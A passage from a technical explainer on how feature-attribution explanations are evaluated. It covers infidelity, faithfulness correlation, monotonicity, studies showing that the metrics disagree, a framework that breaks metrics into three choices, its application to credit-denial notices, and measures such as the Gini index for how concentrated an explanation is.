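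Quantus draws 100 subsets of 224 features by default. Each subset covers 29% of a 28 × 28 pixel image. In a 224 × 224 pixel image, each covers less than half a percent, and about 64% of the pixels will be in none of the 100 subsets. *BEExAI* (Sithakoul, Meftah and Feutry, 2024), a benchmark for tabular data, used 20 subsets, each containing 20% of the features.

Bhatt and colleagues acknowledge that sampling may give an inaccurate estimate. With 100 subsets, a map unrelated to the model will typically have a correlation of about 0.10 above or below zero by chance. With 20 subsets, the figure is about 0.23. Averaging over a thousand inputs removes most of this noise, so the metric is better suited to comparing methods than to judging a single explanation.

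### Infidelity

Yeh, Hsieh and colleagues (2019), in *On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity of Explanations*, replaced the correlation with a squared error. Let $I$ be a list of the amounts to subtract from each feature, drawn at random from a distribution that the evaluator chooses. Infidelity is

$$\mathbb{E}_I\left[\left(\sum_i I_i a_i - \big(f(x) - f(x - I)\big)\right)^2\right]$$

The sum is the fall in output that the explanation predicts, and $f(x) - f(x - I)$ is the actual fall. The symbol $\mathbb{E}_I$ means the average over many draws of $I$. A lower score is better, and 0 means every prediction was correct.

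Yeh and colleagues made the change partly to allow ways of altering the input other than setting features to one baseline, such as adding noise or choosing among several baselines. They also chose a squared error because it is easier to minimise than a correlation.

The evaluator has to choose the distribution of $I$ and the number of draws. For images, Yeh and colleagues remove square patches instead of scattered pixels. Quantus does the same, with patches four pixels wide and 10 samples by default. For tabular data, Sithakoul and colleagues add random noise to every column, with a spread equal to the average distance between data points.

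Infidelity is measured in squared units of the model's output, so multiplying both the output and the attributions by 10 multiplies the score by 100. Yeh and colleagues reported an infidelity of 15.99 on CIFAR-10 and 0.25 on ImageNet for the same gradient method, but this difference does not show that gradients explain one model better than the other.

### Monotonicity and non-sensitivity

Nguyen and Rodríguez Martínez argue that the size of an attribution should be proportional to the expected error when the feature's value is unknown. Their monotonicity metric tests a weaker condition by computing the Spearman correlation between the absolute attributions and the expected errors. The score is high when both rank the features in a similar order, whatever the sign or scale of the attributions. The evaluator has to choose a measure of error and a distribution of replacement values.

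Using ranks avoids a problem with the choice of error measure. Suppose that the replacement value in the four-feature example is always 0. The absolute errors are then 4, 3, 2 and 1, which match map A, and the squared errors are 16, 9, 4 and 1, which are proportional to map C. Under strict proportionality, map A would be perfect with absolute error and map C with squared error. The rank version gives both maps 1.00 with either error.

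"Monotonicity" is also the name of another metric. The version Sithakoul and colleagues use restores the features one at a time in order of attribution and measures how often their effects on the output come in the expected order.

Non-sensitivity, also from Nguyen and Rodríguez Martínez, checks the zeros. Let $A_0$ be the set of features with an attribution of zero and $X_0$ the set whose expected error is zero. The score is the number of features that are in one set but not the other:

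$$|A_0 \,\triangle\, X_0|$$

The metric penalises an explanation for giving zero attribution to a feature that matters or nonzero attribution to one that does not, so lower scores are better. The size of the nonzero attributions has no effect on the score. If a model uses every feature, any map without zeros therefore gets a perfect score, even a random one. The evaluator also has to decide what counts as zero, since many methods return tiny values for irrelevant features.

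### Scoring the four-feature example

Removing one feature at a time from $f = 4x_1 + 3x_2 + 2x_3 + x_4$ lowers the output by 4, 3, 2 and 1. The table compares these drops with the three maps and with a copy of map A with every number doubled. When features are removed one at a time, faithfulness correlation and the Pearson version of the faithfulness estimate are the same.

| Map | Attributions | Correlation | Infidelity | Monotonicity | Non-sensitivity |
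|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4, 3, 2, 1 | 1.00 | 0 | 1.00 | 0 |
| B | 4, 0, 0, 0 | 0.77 | 3.5 | 0.77 | 3 |
| C | 5.33, 3, 1.33, 0.33 | 0.98 | 0.67 | 1.00 | 0 |
| A doubled | 8, 6, 4, 2 | 1.00 | 7.5 | 1.00 | 0 |

For map B, the errors are 0, 3, 2 and 1, and their squares average 14/4 = 3.5. For the doubled map, the errors are 4, 3, 2 and 1, and their squares average 30/4 = 7.5.

Correlation and infidelity both rank the three original maps A, C, B from best to worst, but they rank the doubled map differently. The doubled map has a better correlation than map B (1.00 versus 0.77) but a worse infidelity (7.5 versus 3.5, where lower is better). This is because multiplying every attribution by the same positive number leaves the correlation unchanged but changes every prediction used to calculate infidelity.

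An all-zero map also has an infidelity of 7.5, since its errors are again 4, 3, 2 and 1. The doubled map has the order and proportions exactly right, but it scores no better than the all-zero map.

Whether that is reasonable depends on how people will read the numbers. If a lender tells an applicant that a short employment history lowered their score by 40 points, and the true figure is 20, the error matters. But software usually rescales a heatmap's values before choosing the colours, so the doubled map would look identical to the original. Grad-CAM's values are not meant to add up to the output, so plain infidelity penalises it for its units.

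Adding a constant to every attribution also leaves the correlation unchanged. The map (14, 13, 12, 11) makes the four features look almost equally important, although the first matters four times as much as the last. Its correlation is still 1.00, while its infidelity is 100.

There is a version of infidelity that ignores scale but not added constants. According to Captum's *Metrics*, the documentation of a library of attribution methods, an optional setting first multiplies the predictions by

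$$\beta = \frac{\mathbb{E}[\text{predicted} \times \text{observed}]}{\mathbb{E}[\text{predicted}^2]}$$

This is the factor that brings the predictions as close as possible to the observed changes. For the doubled map it is ½, which lowers infidelity from 7.5 to 0. Map B stays at 3.5, so the doubled map now ranks ahead of it. Map C improves slightly to 0.44, and the map (14, 13, 12, 11) drops from 100 to 0.79.

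Captum leaves the factor off by default, while attribench, another evaluation library, applies it. According to Captum's documentation, the code released with the paper by Yeh and colleagues also includes the factor, although the published definition does not. If a paper doesn't name the software and settings it used, "infidelity" may refer to either version.

### The perturbations decide which map is best

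Changing the perturbations can also reverse an infidelity ranking. Suppose the evaluator removes all four features at once instead of one at a time. The output falls by 10, and any map whose entries add up to 10 predicts this correctly. Maps A and C both score 0, as does (1, 2, 3, 4), which ranks the features in reverse order. Map B predicts a fall of 4 and scores 36.

Yeh and colleagues worked out which explanation has the lowest infidelity under several kinds of perturbation:

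- Replacing the whole input with a baseline favours any map that satisfies completeness.
- Very small changes to one feature at a time favour the gradient.
- Removing one feature at a time favours occlusion.
- Removing random subsets, with particular weights for their sizes, favours Shapley values.

They present this as a way to unify existing methods and design new ones. It also means that an evaluator's choice of perturbation partly determines in advance which method scores best. An occlusion map that scores best on a test based on single removals has only been checked against the numbers used to compute it. Infidelity is more informative when the perturbations match what the reader wants to know, such as how the output would respond to realistic changes in an applicant's record.

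The values in $I$ must also suit the type of map. Ancona and colleagues call rates such as the gradient "local" attributions and contributions such as the entries of map A "global" ones. In their investment example, withdrawing the 1,000 in the second investment lowers the final capital by 10,000. The gradient for that investment is 10, so multiplying it by 1,000 correctly predicts the fall. Input times gradient is already 10,000, so multiplying it by 1,000 again predicts a fall of 10 million. For contributions, $I$ must contain only ones and zeros that mark which features to remove. Captum has a setting for this, and Yeh and colleagues recommend comparing the two kinds of map separately.

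Mixing them may explain a strange result in the benchmark by Sithakoul and colleagues, which scored six methods on a neural network trained on the Diamonds dataset, a regression task with nine features. Plain gradients had the worst faithfulness correlation (0.302, compared with 0.728 to 0.884 for the other methods) but the best infidelity (0.098). The correlation test replaced features with zero, which suits contributions, while the infidelity test added noise, which suits rates.

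The gradient's lead in infidelity was also tiny. All six methods scored between 0.098 and 0.107, with standard deviations of 0.003 or 0.004. One possible reason is that Sithakoul and colleagues take the absolute values of attributions in regression tasks. Without the signs, an explanation cannot predict whether a change will raise or lower the output, so even a good method may score badly.

### When features interact

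Each of these metrics either tests features one at a time or assumes that the effect of a group of features is the sum of their attributions. Neither approach works well when features interact. For example, if $f = x_1 x_2$, the input is (1, 1) and the baseline is 0, then removing either feature lowers the output by 1, and so does removing both. To predict all three drops, the two attributions would each have to equal 1 and also sum to 1, which is impossible.

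The infidelity of three candidate maps depends on which removals the evaluator includes:

| Attributions | One feature at a time | Both together | All three removals |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1), from occlusion | 0 | 1 | 0.33 |
| (½, ½), from Integrated Gradients | 0.25 | 0 | 0.17 |
| (⅔, ⅔) | 0.11 | 0.11 | 0.11 |

Each map has the lowest error in one column. The map (⅔, ⅔) is best when all three removals count equally, although it gives neither the effect of removing one feature nor the effect of removing both. No pair of numbers can bring the error below 0.11 in that case, so the remaining error comes from the format of the explanation. On a real network, a high infidelity could mean that the method is poor or that the features interact strongly, and the score alone does not show which. With single removals, the correlation is undefined for this model because both falls in output are equal.

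A larger example from Shanklin and colleagues shows that a map with a perfect score on single removals can greatly underestimate the effect of removing features together. Their model has four features and an output of 20. Removing the features one at a time lowers the output by 12, 3, 2 and 1, so the map (12, 3, 2, 1) has an infidelity of 0 on single removals. The map predicts that removing the last two features together will lower the output by 3, but the output falls by 19. Each of the two can largely substitute for the other, so removing only one has little effect.

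Non-sensitivity also misses interactions between features. In the film review where either "superb" or "excellent" is enough for a positive label, changing only one of them may have no effect on the output, so the metric counts both words as unused. It then records two errors for an explanation that divides the credit between them and none for an explanation that gives neither word any credit. Nguyen and Rodríguez Martínez say that monotonicity and non-sensitivity account only for individual features, and they proposed effective complexity partly to cover interactions.

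Ancona and colleagues call an attribution method "sensitive-$n$" if the attributions of every subset of $n$ features add up to the fall in output when those features are removed. They proved that the methods they studied satisfy this for all values of $n$ only when the model behaves linearly. An explanation of four features has four numbers, but there are 15 groups of features to remove, and when features interact, each group can have its own effect.

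They therefore measured the correlation at many subset sizes, from one feature to about 80% of them, using 100 random subsets per size and averaging over a thousand inputs. Occlusion did best for the smallest subsets, but its correlation fell steadily as the subsets grew. They recommend Integrated Gradients or LRP for capturing the combined effect of many features. On a shallow network that classified film reviews, all the methods had almost perfect correlations at nearly every size, because each word contributed more or less independently. Faithfulness correlation at a single subset size gives one point on the curve of correlation against subset size, and choosing a small size favours occlusion.

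## Why faithfulness metrics contradict one another

Even in a model with four features and no interactions, correlation ranks the doubled copy of map A above map B, while infidelity ranks it below. On real models, such disagreements are common enough to change which attribution method looks best. They could arise because the metrics measure the same quantity with error, because they measure competing concepts, or because "faithfulness" is not fully defined and each metric reflects a different way of completing the definition.

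### How consistent the scores are

*Sanity Checks for Saliency Metrics* (Tomsett, Harborne and colleagues, 2019) borrows its methods from psychometrics, the study of psychological testing. Psychologists usually have no true value to check a personality test against, but they can still check whether it gives consistent results. A test must be consistent to measure the right thing well, though a consistent test may still measure the wrong thing.

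In Tomsett and colleagues' analogy, the attribution methods are tests, a faithfulness metric scores them, and each image is a rater who administers every test. If the metric is reliable, the raters should broadly agree on which method is best. The team trained one network on CIFAR-10 and explained its outputs on all 10,000 test images with gradients, input times gradient, DeepSHAP and deep Taylor decomposition, a relative of LRP. They added maps from an edge detector, which traces the outlines in an image without using the network. They scored the maps with the faithfulness estimate and with AOPC in both MoRF and LeRF order. They ran each metric twice, replacing removed pixels with the average colour and then with random colours.

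They measured the agreement between images with Krippendorff's alpha:

$$\alpha = 1 - \frac{D_o}{D_e}$$

Here $D_o$ is how much the rankings from different images disagree, and $D_e$ is how much they would disagree by chance. Alpha is 1 if every image ranks the methods in the same order and 0 if the rankings agree no more than they would by chance. Researchers often treat values below 0.65 as unreliable.

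The highest alpha was 0.48, for AOPC in MoRF order after 100 pixels were replaced with the average colour. At that value, the rankings disagreed about half as much as random ones would. Part of the agreement came from the edge detector, which the metric consistently ranked low across images. Without the edge detector, alpha fell to 0.37. With random colours, alpha was 0.22 with the edge detector included and 0.13 without it. For the faithfulness estimate, alpha never exceeded 0.18.

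Tomsett and colleagues call the analogy imperfect. Human raters all assess the same person, whereas each image has its own set of explanations. If DeepSHAP really explains frogs better than ships, even a perfect metric would rank the methods differently on the two and so produce a low alpha. A low alpha therefore doesn't prove that a metric is faulty, but it does mean that an average over thousands of images is a poor guide to which method will score best on the next one. This matters to a doctor or loan officer who relies on a single explanation.

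Tomsett and colleagues also compared the scores that different metrics gave to the same explanations. They calculated the rank correlation across images separately for each of the five sets of maps:

| Scores compared | Lowest correlation | Highest correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Faithfulness estimate and AOPC in MoRF order | 0.00 | 0.34 |
| Faithfulness estimate and AOPC in LeRF order | −0.22 | −0.09 |
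| AOPC in MoRF order and in LeRF order | 0.11 | 0.77 |
| AOPC in MoRF order with average and with random colours | 0.57 | 0.77 |

A low AOPC is good in LeRF order, so the negative numbers in the second row indicate weak agreement. The positive numbers in the third row mean that a method often did well in one order on the same images where it did badly in the other. A likely reason is that the network loses confidence on some images whichever pixels are missing, which raises both AOPC values. If so, each score partly reflects the image rather than the explanation.

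The average scores were inconsistent too. In MoRF order, input times gradient scored best with the average colour, and DeepSHAP scored best with random colours. In LeRF order, the edge detector and deep Taylor decomposition had the best scores, DeepSHAP was third, and input times gradient was last. The edge detector, which does not use the network at all, therefore scored better than at least three of the four real attribution methods.

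Tomsett and colleagues suggest two causes. The edge detector and deep Taylor decomposition give low values to large areas of even colour, such as sky, and painting over these with the average colour removes little information. Input times gradient and DeepSHAP give some pixels negative values, and LeRF order removes the most negative pixels first. Removing them should raise the output, but the network was already more than 99% confident on 59% of the images, so the output could hardly rise. On the 1,600 images where its confidence was 80% or less, these two methods did better than a random ordering.

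All of these results come from one network and one dataset. Tomsett and colleagues present them as an illustration that such metrics can be unreliable, and recommend that users repeat the checks on their own models.

### What later comparisons confirm and revise

Stassin, Englebert and colleagues (2023), in *An Experimental Investigation into the Evaluation of Explainability Methods*, tested nine attribution methods on two ImageNet networks and one CIFAR-10 network. They averaged each metric over 2,000 images and compared the resulting rankings of the methods. No two of the six faithfulness metrics correlated significantly on all three networks. The metrics disagree less than this suggests, because with only twelve sets of maps to rank and fifteen pairs of metrics to test, a correlation had to reach roughly 0.6 to count as significant. The correlation between two of the metrics, faithfulness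 correlation and faithfulness estimate, was 0.82 on one ImageNet network and 0.73 on the other.

A metric's rankings can depend heavily on which pixels replace the removed ones. One study ran each metric with black, white, random and uniform replacement pixels. For pixel flipping, the rankings from two different replacements sometimes had a correlation below 0.2, so two papers could both use pixel flipping and reach nearly unrelated conclusions. A metric that removes square patches was much more consistent, with correlations above 0.85 throughout.

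Three of the twelve sets of maps were dummies with no information about the network: random numbers, an edge detector and a fixed bright spot in the centre of the image. A good faithfulness metric should rank all three near the bottom, but no metric did so on every network and dataset. Pixel flipping even gave the random maps a good rank on one type of network. This is less surprising given that Hooker and colleagues found that removing pixels at random was enough to destroy a network's accuracy.

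Barr, Fatsi and colleagues (2023), in *The Disagreement Problem in Faithfulness Metrics*, asked whether the problem extends to tabular data. They trained a linear model and a neural network on each of five datasets, and explained the outputs using DeepSHAP, KernelSHAP and Integrated Gradients with four baselines each. They also included random numbers as explanations. They compared three metrics:

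- **Ablation** is a removal curve that tracks the accuracy of the model over many inputs.
- **Prediction gap on important features (PGI)** adds noise to the top $k$ features and measures the average size of the change in the output.
- **Bottleneck distance** compares the overall shape of one method's explanations with the shapes that the other methods produce.

The appendix to Barr and colleagues' paper supports a milder conclusion than the "little consensus" they report among the metrics. On each of the five datasets, ablation and PGI have the same top three explanations in the same order. Only bottleneck distance has a different top three, and it hardly measures faithfulness. It gives higher scores to explanations that resemble the others, so, as Barr and colleagues acknowledge, it will probably select a poor one if most of the candidates are poor. Ablation and PGI do disagree further down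 the rankings.

Their stronger evidence is that PGI's rankings depend on its settings. On a dataset of spam emails with 57 features, they varied $k$ and compared baselines for Integrated Gradients. The best baseline was examples from the opposite class for $k$ up to 11, a sample of the training data for $k$ from 12 to 41, and the median of each feature for larger $k$. There is no theoretical basis for choosing one $k$ over another. Changing the type of noise also changed the ranking, and under one type, random numbers scored better than Integrated Gradients with the median baseline.

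Barr and colleagues also deliberately worsened explanations by shuffling a growing share of them among inputs. Ablation scores got steadily worse as the share grew. Bottleneck distance hardly changed until more than half of the explanations were mismatched, and PGI moved up and down. Chan, Kong and Liang (2022), in *A Comparative Study of Faithfulness Metrics for Model Interpretability Methods*, found that metrics commonly used for text models also give conflicting rankings of explanations.

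The most recent comparison, *DocXEval* (Saifullah, Dembinsky and colleagues, 2026), found more agreement. It scored 13 attribution methods on four models that process documents such as receipts and forms, using eight datasets. AOPC, sufficiency, faithfulness correlation and the faithfulness estimate ranked the methods in similar orders. Infidelity and one version of monotonicity agreed with none of the others, because infidelity gave nearly identical scores to all but two of the methods, and the monotonicity metric was a pass-or-fail test that almost every explanation failed.

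Several features of the study would reduce noise. Saifullah and colleagues grouped pixels into patches and word fragments into words, and used the same groups for every method. They also tried several replacement values for each type of input and chose the one that harmed the model's performance least when they removed features at random. They reasoned that every replacement removes the same information, so any extra harm probably comes from unfamiliar inputs.

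However, some of the agreement may come from these shared choices, since metrics that share a bias will agree with one another. The metrics used the same replacement values and groups as the attribution methods. Occlusion, which had the best results overall, calculates its attributions in much the same way as the metrics evaluate them.

Saifullah and colleagues also ranked methods by their averages over whole datasets, whereas Tomsett and colleagues found low correlations between scores for individual images. Both results can be true, because metrics can agree on which method is better on average and still disagree about the explanation of a particular prediction.

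### Three choices behind every metric

These studies measure disagreement without saying what would settle it. Shanklin and colleagues approached the problem from the other end, by taking the formulas apart. They argue that every metric of this kind makes three choices:

1. which altered inputs to compare with the original input
2. which response from the model counts in the explanation's favour
3. how to combine the results into one score

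In symbols, the score of an explanation $e$ for the input $x$ is

$$\mathrm{Faith}(e) = \mathcal{A}_{\omega \sim \nu}\big[\ell(\omega)\big]$$

$\omega$ is one comparison, $\nu$ is the distribution the comparisons are drawn from, $\ell$ scores the model's response, and $\mathcal{A}$ combines the scores. For infidelity, $\nu$ is a distribution over random perturbations, $\ell$ is the squared error of the predicted change, negated so that higher is better, and $\mathcal{A}$ is the average.

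They rewrote eight metrics in this form and checked that each new version ranks any two explanations exactly as the original does. The eight fall into three groups:

| Group | Metric | Altered inputs | Favourable response | Combined by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correspondence | Infidelity | Random perturbations | The change matches the prediction | Average |
| Correspondence | Faithfulness correlation | Random subsets removed | Larger attribution sums go with larger falls | Correlation |
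| Dependence | Comprehensiveness | Selected features removed | The output falls | One comparison |
| Dependence | AOPC | Top $k$ features removed, for many $k$ | The output falls | Average |
| Dependence | PGI | Noise added to the top $k$ features | The output changes in either direction | Average |
| Retained support | Sufficiency | Only the selected features kept | The output stays high | One comparison |
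| Retained support | Insertion | Top $k$ features restored, for many $k$ | The output is high | Average |
| Retained support | PGU | Noise added to all but the top $k$ features | The output barely changes | Average |

PGU is the prediction gap on unimportant features, the counterpart of PGI.

Comprehensiveness and AOPC reward the same change in a model's output when features are removed, and differ only in whether they test one set of features or many. PGI differs from comprehensiveness in a way that is easy to miss in the original formulas. It rewards any large change in the output, while comprehensiveness rewards only a fall. Suppose an explanation of a loan model ranks features by absolute value and puts a past default first, because it lowered the applicant's approval score. Removing the default raises the score a great deal, so the explanation scores well on PGI and poorly on comprehensiveness.

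The groups also test different claims about the model. A correspondence metric tests whether the attributions predict how the model's output changes when the input changes. A dependence metric tests whether the model needs the features the explanation picks out, and a retained-support metric tests whether those features are enough on their own.

### A proof that the rankings can reverse

Shanklin and colleagues prove that infidelity, sufficiency and comprehensiveness can each reverse the ranking given by either of the others. The proof uses the model with an output of 20 in which removing one feature at a time lowers the output by 12, 3, 2 and 1. Sufficiency and comprehensiveness also require its output when only two features are present:

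| Features present | Output |
|---|---|
| $x_1, x_2$ | 1 |
| $x_2, x_3$ | 7 |
| $x_3, x_4$ | 6 |
| $x_1, x_4$ | 5 |

There are three candidate explanations. For sufficiency and comprehensiveness, each explanation selects its two highest-ranked features, and infidelity uses single removals.

| Attributions | Selected features | Infidelity (lower is better) | Sufficiency (lower is better) | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) |
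|---|---|---|---|---|
| (12, 3, 2, 1) | $x_1, x_2$ | 0 | 19 | 14 |
| (2, 4, 3, 1) | $x_2, x_3$ | 25.5 | 13 | 15 |
| (2, 1, 4, 3) | $x_3, x_4$ | 28 | 14 | 19 |

For example, keeping only $x_2$ and $x_3$ gives an output of 7, so the second explanation has a sufficiency of 20 − 7 = 13. Removing them leaves $x_1$ and $x_4$, which give an output of 5, so its comprehensiveness is 20 − 5 = 15.

A different explanation scores best on each metric. The first explanation perfectly predicts the effect of removing any single feature, yet keeping only its two highest-ranked features preserves just 1 of the 20 units of output. The model is fairly ordinary, since adding a feature never lowers its output.

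This example relies on interactions between features, but some reversals occur without them. In the model $f = 4x_1 + 3x_2 + 2x_3 + x_4$, one map doubles every contribution, giving (8, 6, 4, 2), and another swaps the middle two, giving (4, 2, 3, 1). The swapped map has the better infidelity, at 0.5 against 7.5. But the doubled map has the better comprehensiveness, at 7 against 6, because its top two features are the two largest contributors, $x_1$ and $x_2$, while the swapped map's are $x_1$ and $x_3$.

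A proof of this kind shows that reversals are possible but not how often they happen. Sufficiency and the removal metrics mostly agreed on the document models that Saifullah and colleagues tested. Even so, the proof rules out treating any one of the three metrics as a substitute for the others.

### Error, rival concepts or an unfinished definition

Some of the disagreement between faithfulness metrics is measurement error, which better metrics should reduce. On CIFAR-10, Tomsett and colleagues found that removing the most relevant pixels first (MoRF) and removing the least relevant first (LeRF) ranked saliency methods in opposite orders. Much of this kind of disagreement disappeared on the same dataset when Rong and colleagues filled in the missing pixels less conspicuously. The disagreement that disappeared was an error rather than a difference in aims, because saliency maps are not meant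 to show how a network reacts to grey patches.

Better technique cannot remove all of the disagreement between metrics, though. Every number in the proof is exact, with no sampling and no unfamiliar inputs, yet each of the three metrics still has a different winner. *A Comprehensive and Reliable Feature Attribution Method* (2023) gives a visual example of a legitimate disagreement. For a photograph of a ship, one map marks scattered pixels and another marks a solid region. Removing the marked pixels does more damage with the solid map, because it can take away the ship's outline, which remains visible between scattered gaps. Removing the unmarked pixels also does more damage with the solid map, because it takes away the whole sky. The solid map therefore wins in MoRF order and loses in LeRF order.

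Shanklin and colleagues conclude that most of the differences between the eight metrics arise because faithfulness is not fully specified. Everyone agrees that a faithful explanation must be accurate about the model, but an explanation can only be accurate if it has a definite meaning, and saliency explanations don't come with one. A lender's list of two reasons could mean that the decision depended on those two factors, or that those two alone were enough for it. An attribution vector can be read as a set of predictions, as a ranking or as a way to choose the top few features. The doubled map ranks the features perfectly even though its predictions are badly wrong, and further measurement cannot show which reading is right.

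This argument is convincing, and it does not depend on which metrics are used. Their case against the third possibility, that the metrics measure rival concepts, is weaker. They point out that all eight metrics share a standard of accuracy, since each checks a claim against the model's outputs. A rival concept would have a different standard, such as requiring the model's internal computation to use the features in the explanation.

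But their framework partly guarantees this result. Among other conditions, it requires a metric to assess the model only through its outputs on the original and altered inputs. It excludes ROAR because ROAR retrains the model, and it would also exclude a test that inspected a network's internal computation. Comparing metrics selected this way cannot reveal a dispute about whether outputs are the right evidence. Shanklin and colleagues do limit their conclusion to the kinds of explanation and evaluation they cover.

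A definition from outside the eight also supports the rival-concepts reading. Dasgupta, Frost and Moshkovitz (2022), in *Framework for Evaluating Faithfulness of Local Explanations*, define faithfulness by two properties that don't involve altering inputs. In their example, a classifier labels a landscape "savannah" and gives the explanation "contains a zebra". They call the explanation consistent if all the images that receive it also receive the same label, and sufficient if every image with a zebra in it gets that label, including images with some other explanation. Both scores depend on which images the classifier is used on, so an explanation could be faithful in one country and not in another.

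Their version of sufficiency would fit the framework reasonably well, with real images of zebras as the comparisons. Consistency would not, because it depends on the explanations that other inputs receive. It can also disagree sharply with removal tests. Dasgupta and colleagues prove that SHAP is perfectly consistent because its attributions always add up to the output minus a constant, so two inputs with the same attribution vector must have the same output. The same is true of any method whose attributions add up in this way. One such method could return (1, 2, 3, 4) for the four-feature model, which has the right total but puts the features in reverse order. That explanation gives the worst possible removal curve, even though the method is perfectly consistent. The two metrics therefore seem to test different requirements, rather than complete a single one in different ways.

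The choice between these readings affects what an evaluator should do. Sarpong and Commey, drawing on the results of Tomsett and colleagues, recommend using several metrics and reporting where they disagree. That is sensible if the disagreement is mostly error, because independent errors tend to cancel. If the metrics test different claims, their average has no clear meaning, and the evaluator should first decide what the explanation is supposed to tell its reader. But a company could make this decision after seeing the scores and choose a claim that its explanations happen to satisfy. Shanklin and colleagues ask evaluators to publish their choices and their reasons, which would make this easier to spot but would not prevent it.

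### The case of credit-denial notices

Shanklin and colleagues test their approach on credit decisions, where the law sets requirements for explanations. Since 1976, US lenders that refuse an application for credit have had to give the applicant the "principal reasons". Under the official interpretation of the regulation, these reasons must "accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored". A lender does not have to explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant, and the regulation prescribes no particular method for choosing the reasons.

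An unfaithful notice defeats both purposes of the notices. The first is to discourage discrimination, on the theory that lenders who must explain their decisions are less likely to discriminate. The second is to educate applicants so that they can improve their applications or correct mistakes in their records.

The procedure they examine comes from Nair and colleagues at the bank Wells Fargo, which later applied for a patent on it. It groups related features into factors that an applicant would understand, such as credit history. It then compares the applicant with a reference profile that the model would approve, and uses Shapley values to divide the difference in their scores among the factors. The score is the log-odds of default, a rescaled probability that is higher for riskier applicants. The notice lists the factors with the largest shares.

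Shanklin and colleagues show that this way of generating notices is equivalent to choosing the notice with the best score on a variant of faithfulness correlation. The variant replaces groups of the applicant's factors with the reference values, then correlates the resulting fall in the risk score with the fraction of the named factors that were in each group. The groups are weighted unequally; with four factors, for example, each single factor and each group of three has twice the weight of each pair. Anyone who uses the procedure therefore commits to a particular reference profile and way of treating interactions, and can be asked to defend both.

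The reference profile matters because it can change the reasons. Suppose each missing year of credit history adds 0.3 to the risk score, and each extra 10 percentage points of credit utilisation, the share of available credit in use, adds 0.5. An applicant has 3 years of history and 50% utilisation. The contributions depend on the reference:

| Reference profile | Contribution of history | Contribution of utilisation |
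|---|---|---|
| Excellent applicant: 15 years, 10% | 3.6 | 2.0 |
| Barely approved applicant: 6 years, 20% | 0.9 | 1.5 |

A notice with one reason would name history in the first case and utilisation in the second.

Shanklin and colleagues argue that a reference close to the approval threshold suits this setting. The notice explains why the lender refused the application instead of approving it, so the natural comparison is with someone who was approved. One of the two example methods in the official interpretation compares the applicant with people at or slightly above the passing score. A reference near the threshold also shows applicants where they fell short of qualifying, which serves the educational purpose. Nair and colleagues allow for such a reference, but their illustration uses a favourable profile at the 75th percentile of every predictor.

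The setting does not determine how to treat interactions. In an example from Shanklin and colleagues, a short credit history and high utilisation together add 4 to the risk score, but neither adds anything without the other. Late payments add 3 and recent credit inquiries add 2.5, both independently. Shapley values split the joint effect equally, giving history and utilisation 2 each, so a notice with two reasons lists late payments and inquiries. Yet correcting either history or utilisation alone would lower the risk score by 4, more than correcting either listed factor. If the utilisation figure in the applicant's file is wrong, the notice gives the applicant no reason to check it.

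Ranking factors by the effect of correcting each one alone would fix this example but fail in others. Suppose a penalty applies if either of two factors is bad, and both are. Correcting only one leaves the penalty in place, so the ranking attributes none of the penalty to either factor, although together they cause all of it. The same problem arose with "superb" and "excellent" in the film review. Shapley values handle this better because they would split the penalty between the two factors.

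The regulation does not specify whether a principal reason is a factor with a large share of the responsibility or one whose correction would help the applicant most. Shanklin and colleagues do not propose an answer. They also leave two of their three choices for future work, which are what response counts as favourable and how to combine the results. Their analysis therefore justifies only part of the remaining choice, the reference profile, in a setting with unusually detailed rules. Most saliency explanations are not covered by any regulation, so an evaluator would have to justify all three choices from the purpose of the explanation alone.

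## Measuring how concentrated an explanation is

A credit-denial notice has room for only a few reasons, but an attribution vector has a number for every feature. If two features account for most of the total, a lender can name those two and leave out little. If fifty features have similar attributions, any short list leaves out most of them. Measures of concentration are meant to distinguish these cases. The table gives the scores of the three maps of the four-feature model on four such measures. A more concentrated explanation has a higher Gini index and lower scores on the other three.

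| Map | Attributions | Non-zero count | Gini index | Entropy complexity | Effective complexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4, 3, 2, 1 | 4 | 0.25 | 1.28 | 3 |
| B | 4, 0, 0, 0 | 1 | 0.75 | 0 | 3 or 4 |
| C | 5.33, 3, 1.33, 0.33 | 4 | 0.42 | 1.08 | 3 |

Map B has the best non-zero count, Gini index and entropy complexity, but on effective complexity it can only match the other maps or do worse.

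### Counting non-zero attributions

The simplest measure is the number of nonzero attributions. Hurley and Rickard (2008), in *Comparing Measures of Sparsity*, point out that it treats a tiny value the same as a large one, and they consider it completely inappropriate for noisy data.

Attribution methods seldom return exact zeros for features that a neural network uses only slightly. Nguyen and Rodríguez Martínez used gradients, input times gradient and Integrated Gradients to explain how a network classified a short news excerpt by topic. All three methods had a count of 25, so the measure could not distinguish between them.

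An evaluator can instead count only the attributions above a threshold, as the Quantus version of effective complexity does, but the score then depends on the threshold and on the scale of the attributions. With a threshold of 1.5, map A (4, 3, 2, 1) scores three and its doubled copy (8, 6, 4, 2) scores four, although the proportions are identical.

### The Gini index

Economists use the Gini index to measure how unequally wealth is distributed. Chalasani and colleagues apply it to the absolute values of the attributions and call the result sparseness. Let $c_{(1)} \le \dots \le c_{(d)}$ be the absolute attributions of the $d$ features, sorted from smallest to largest. The index is

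$$G = 1 - 2\sum_{k=1}^{d} \frac{c_{(k)}}{\sum_j c_{(j)}} \cdot \frac{d-k+\frac{1}{2}}{d}$$

The first fraction is a feature's share of the total, and the second is a weight that is smaller for larger attributions. For map A, the shares are 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4, and the weights are 0.875, 0.625, 0.375 and 0.125. The weighted sum is 0.375, so $G = 1 - 0.75 = 0.25$.

If all the attributions are equal, the index is 0. If only one is non-zero, the index is $1 - 1/d$, where $d$ is the number of features. This is 0.75 for four features and close to 1 for an image.

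The Gini index is also twice the area between a diagonal line and a curve. The curve plots the cumulative share of the total attribution against the fraction of features included, with features added in order from smallest attribution to largest. It follows the diagonal when all attributions are equal, and it stays low and rises steeply at the end when they are concentrated in a few features.

Hurley and Rickard compared fifteen measures of concentration using six properties. Four of the properties come from the economist Dalton's work on inequality, and most of the six have names that refer to wealth. The table applies each property to map A and also includes entropy complexity, which Hurley and Rickard did not test in this form.

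| Property | Change to map A | Concentration should | Gini index | Entropy complexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (unchanged) | 4, 3, 2, 1 | | 0.25 | 1.28 |
| Robin Hood: move some from a large entry to a small one | 3, 3, 2, 2 | Fall | 0.10 | 1.37 |
| Scaling: multiply every entry | 8, 6, 4, 2 | Stay the same | 0.25 | 1.28 |
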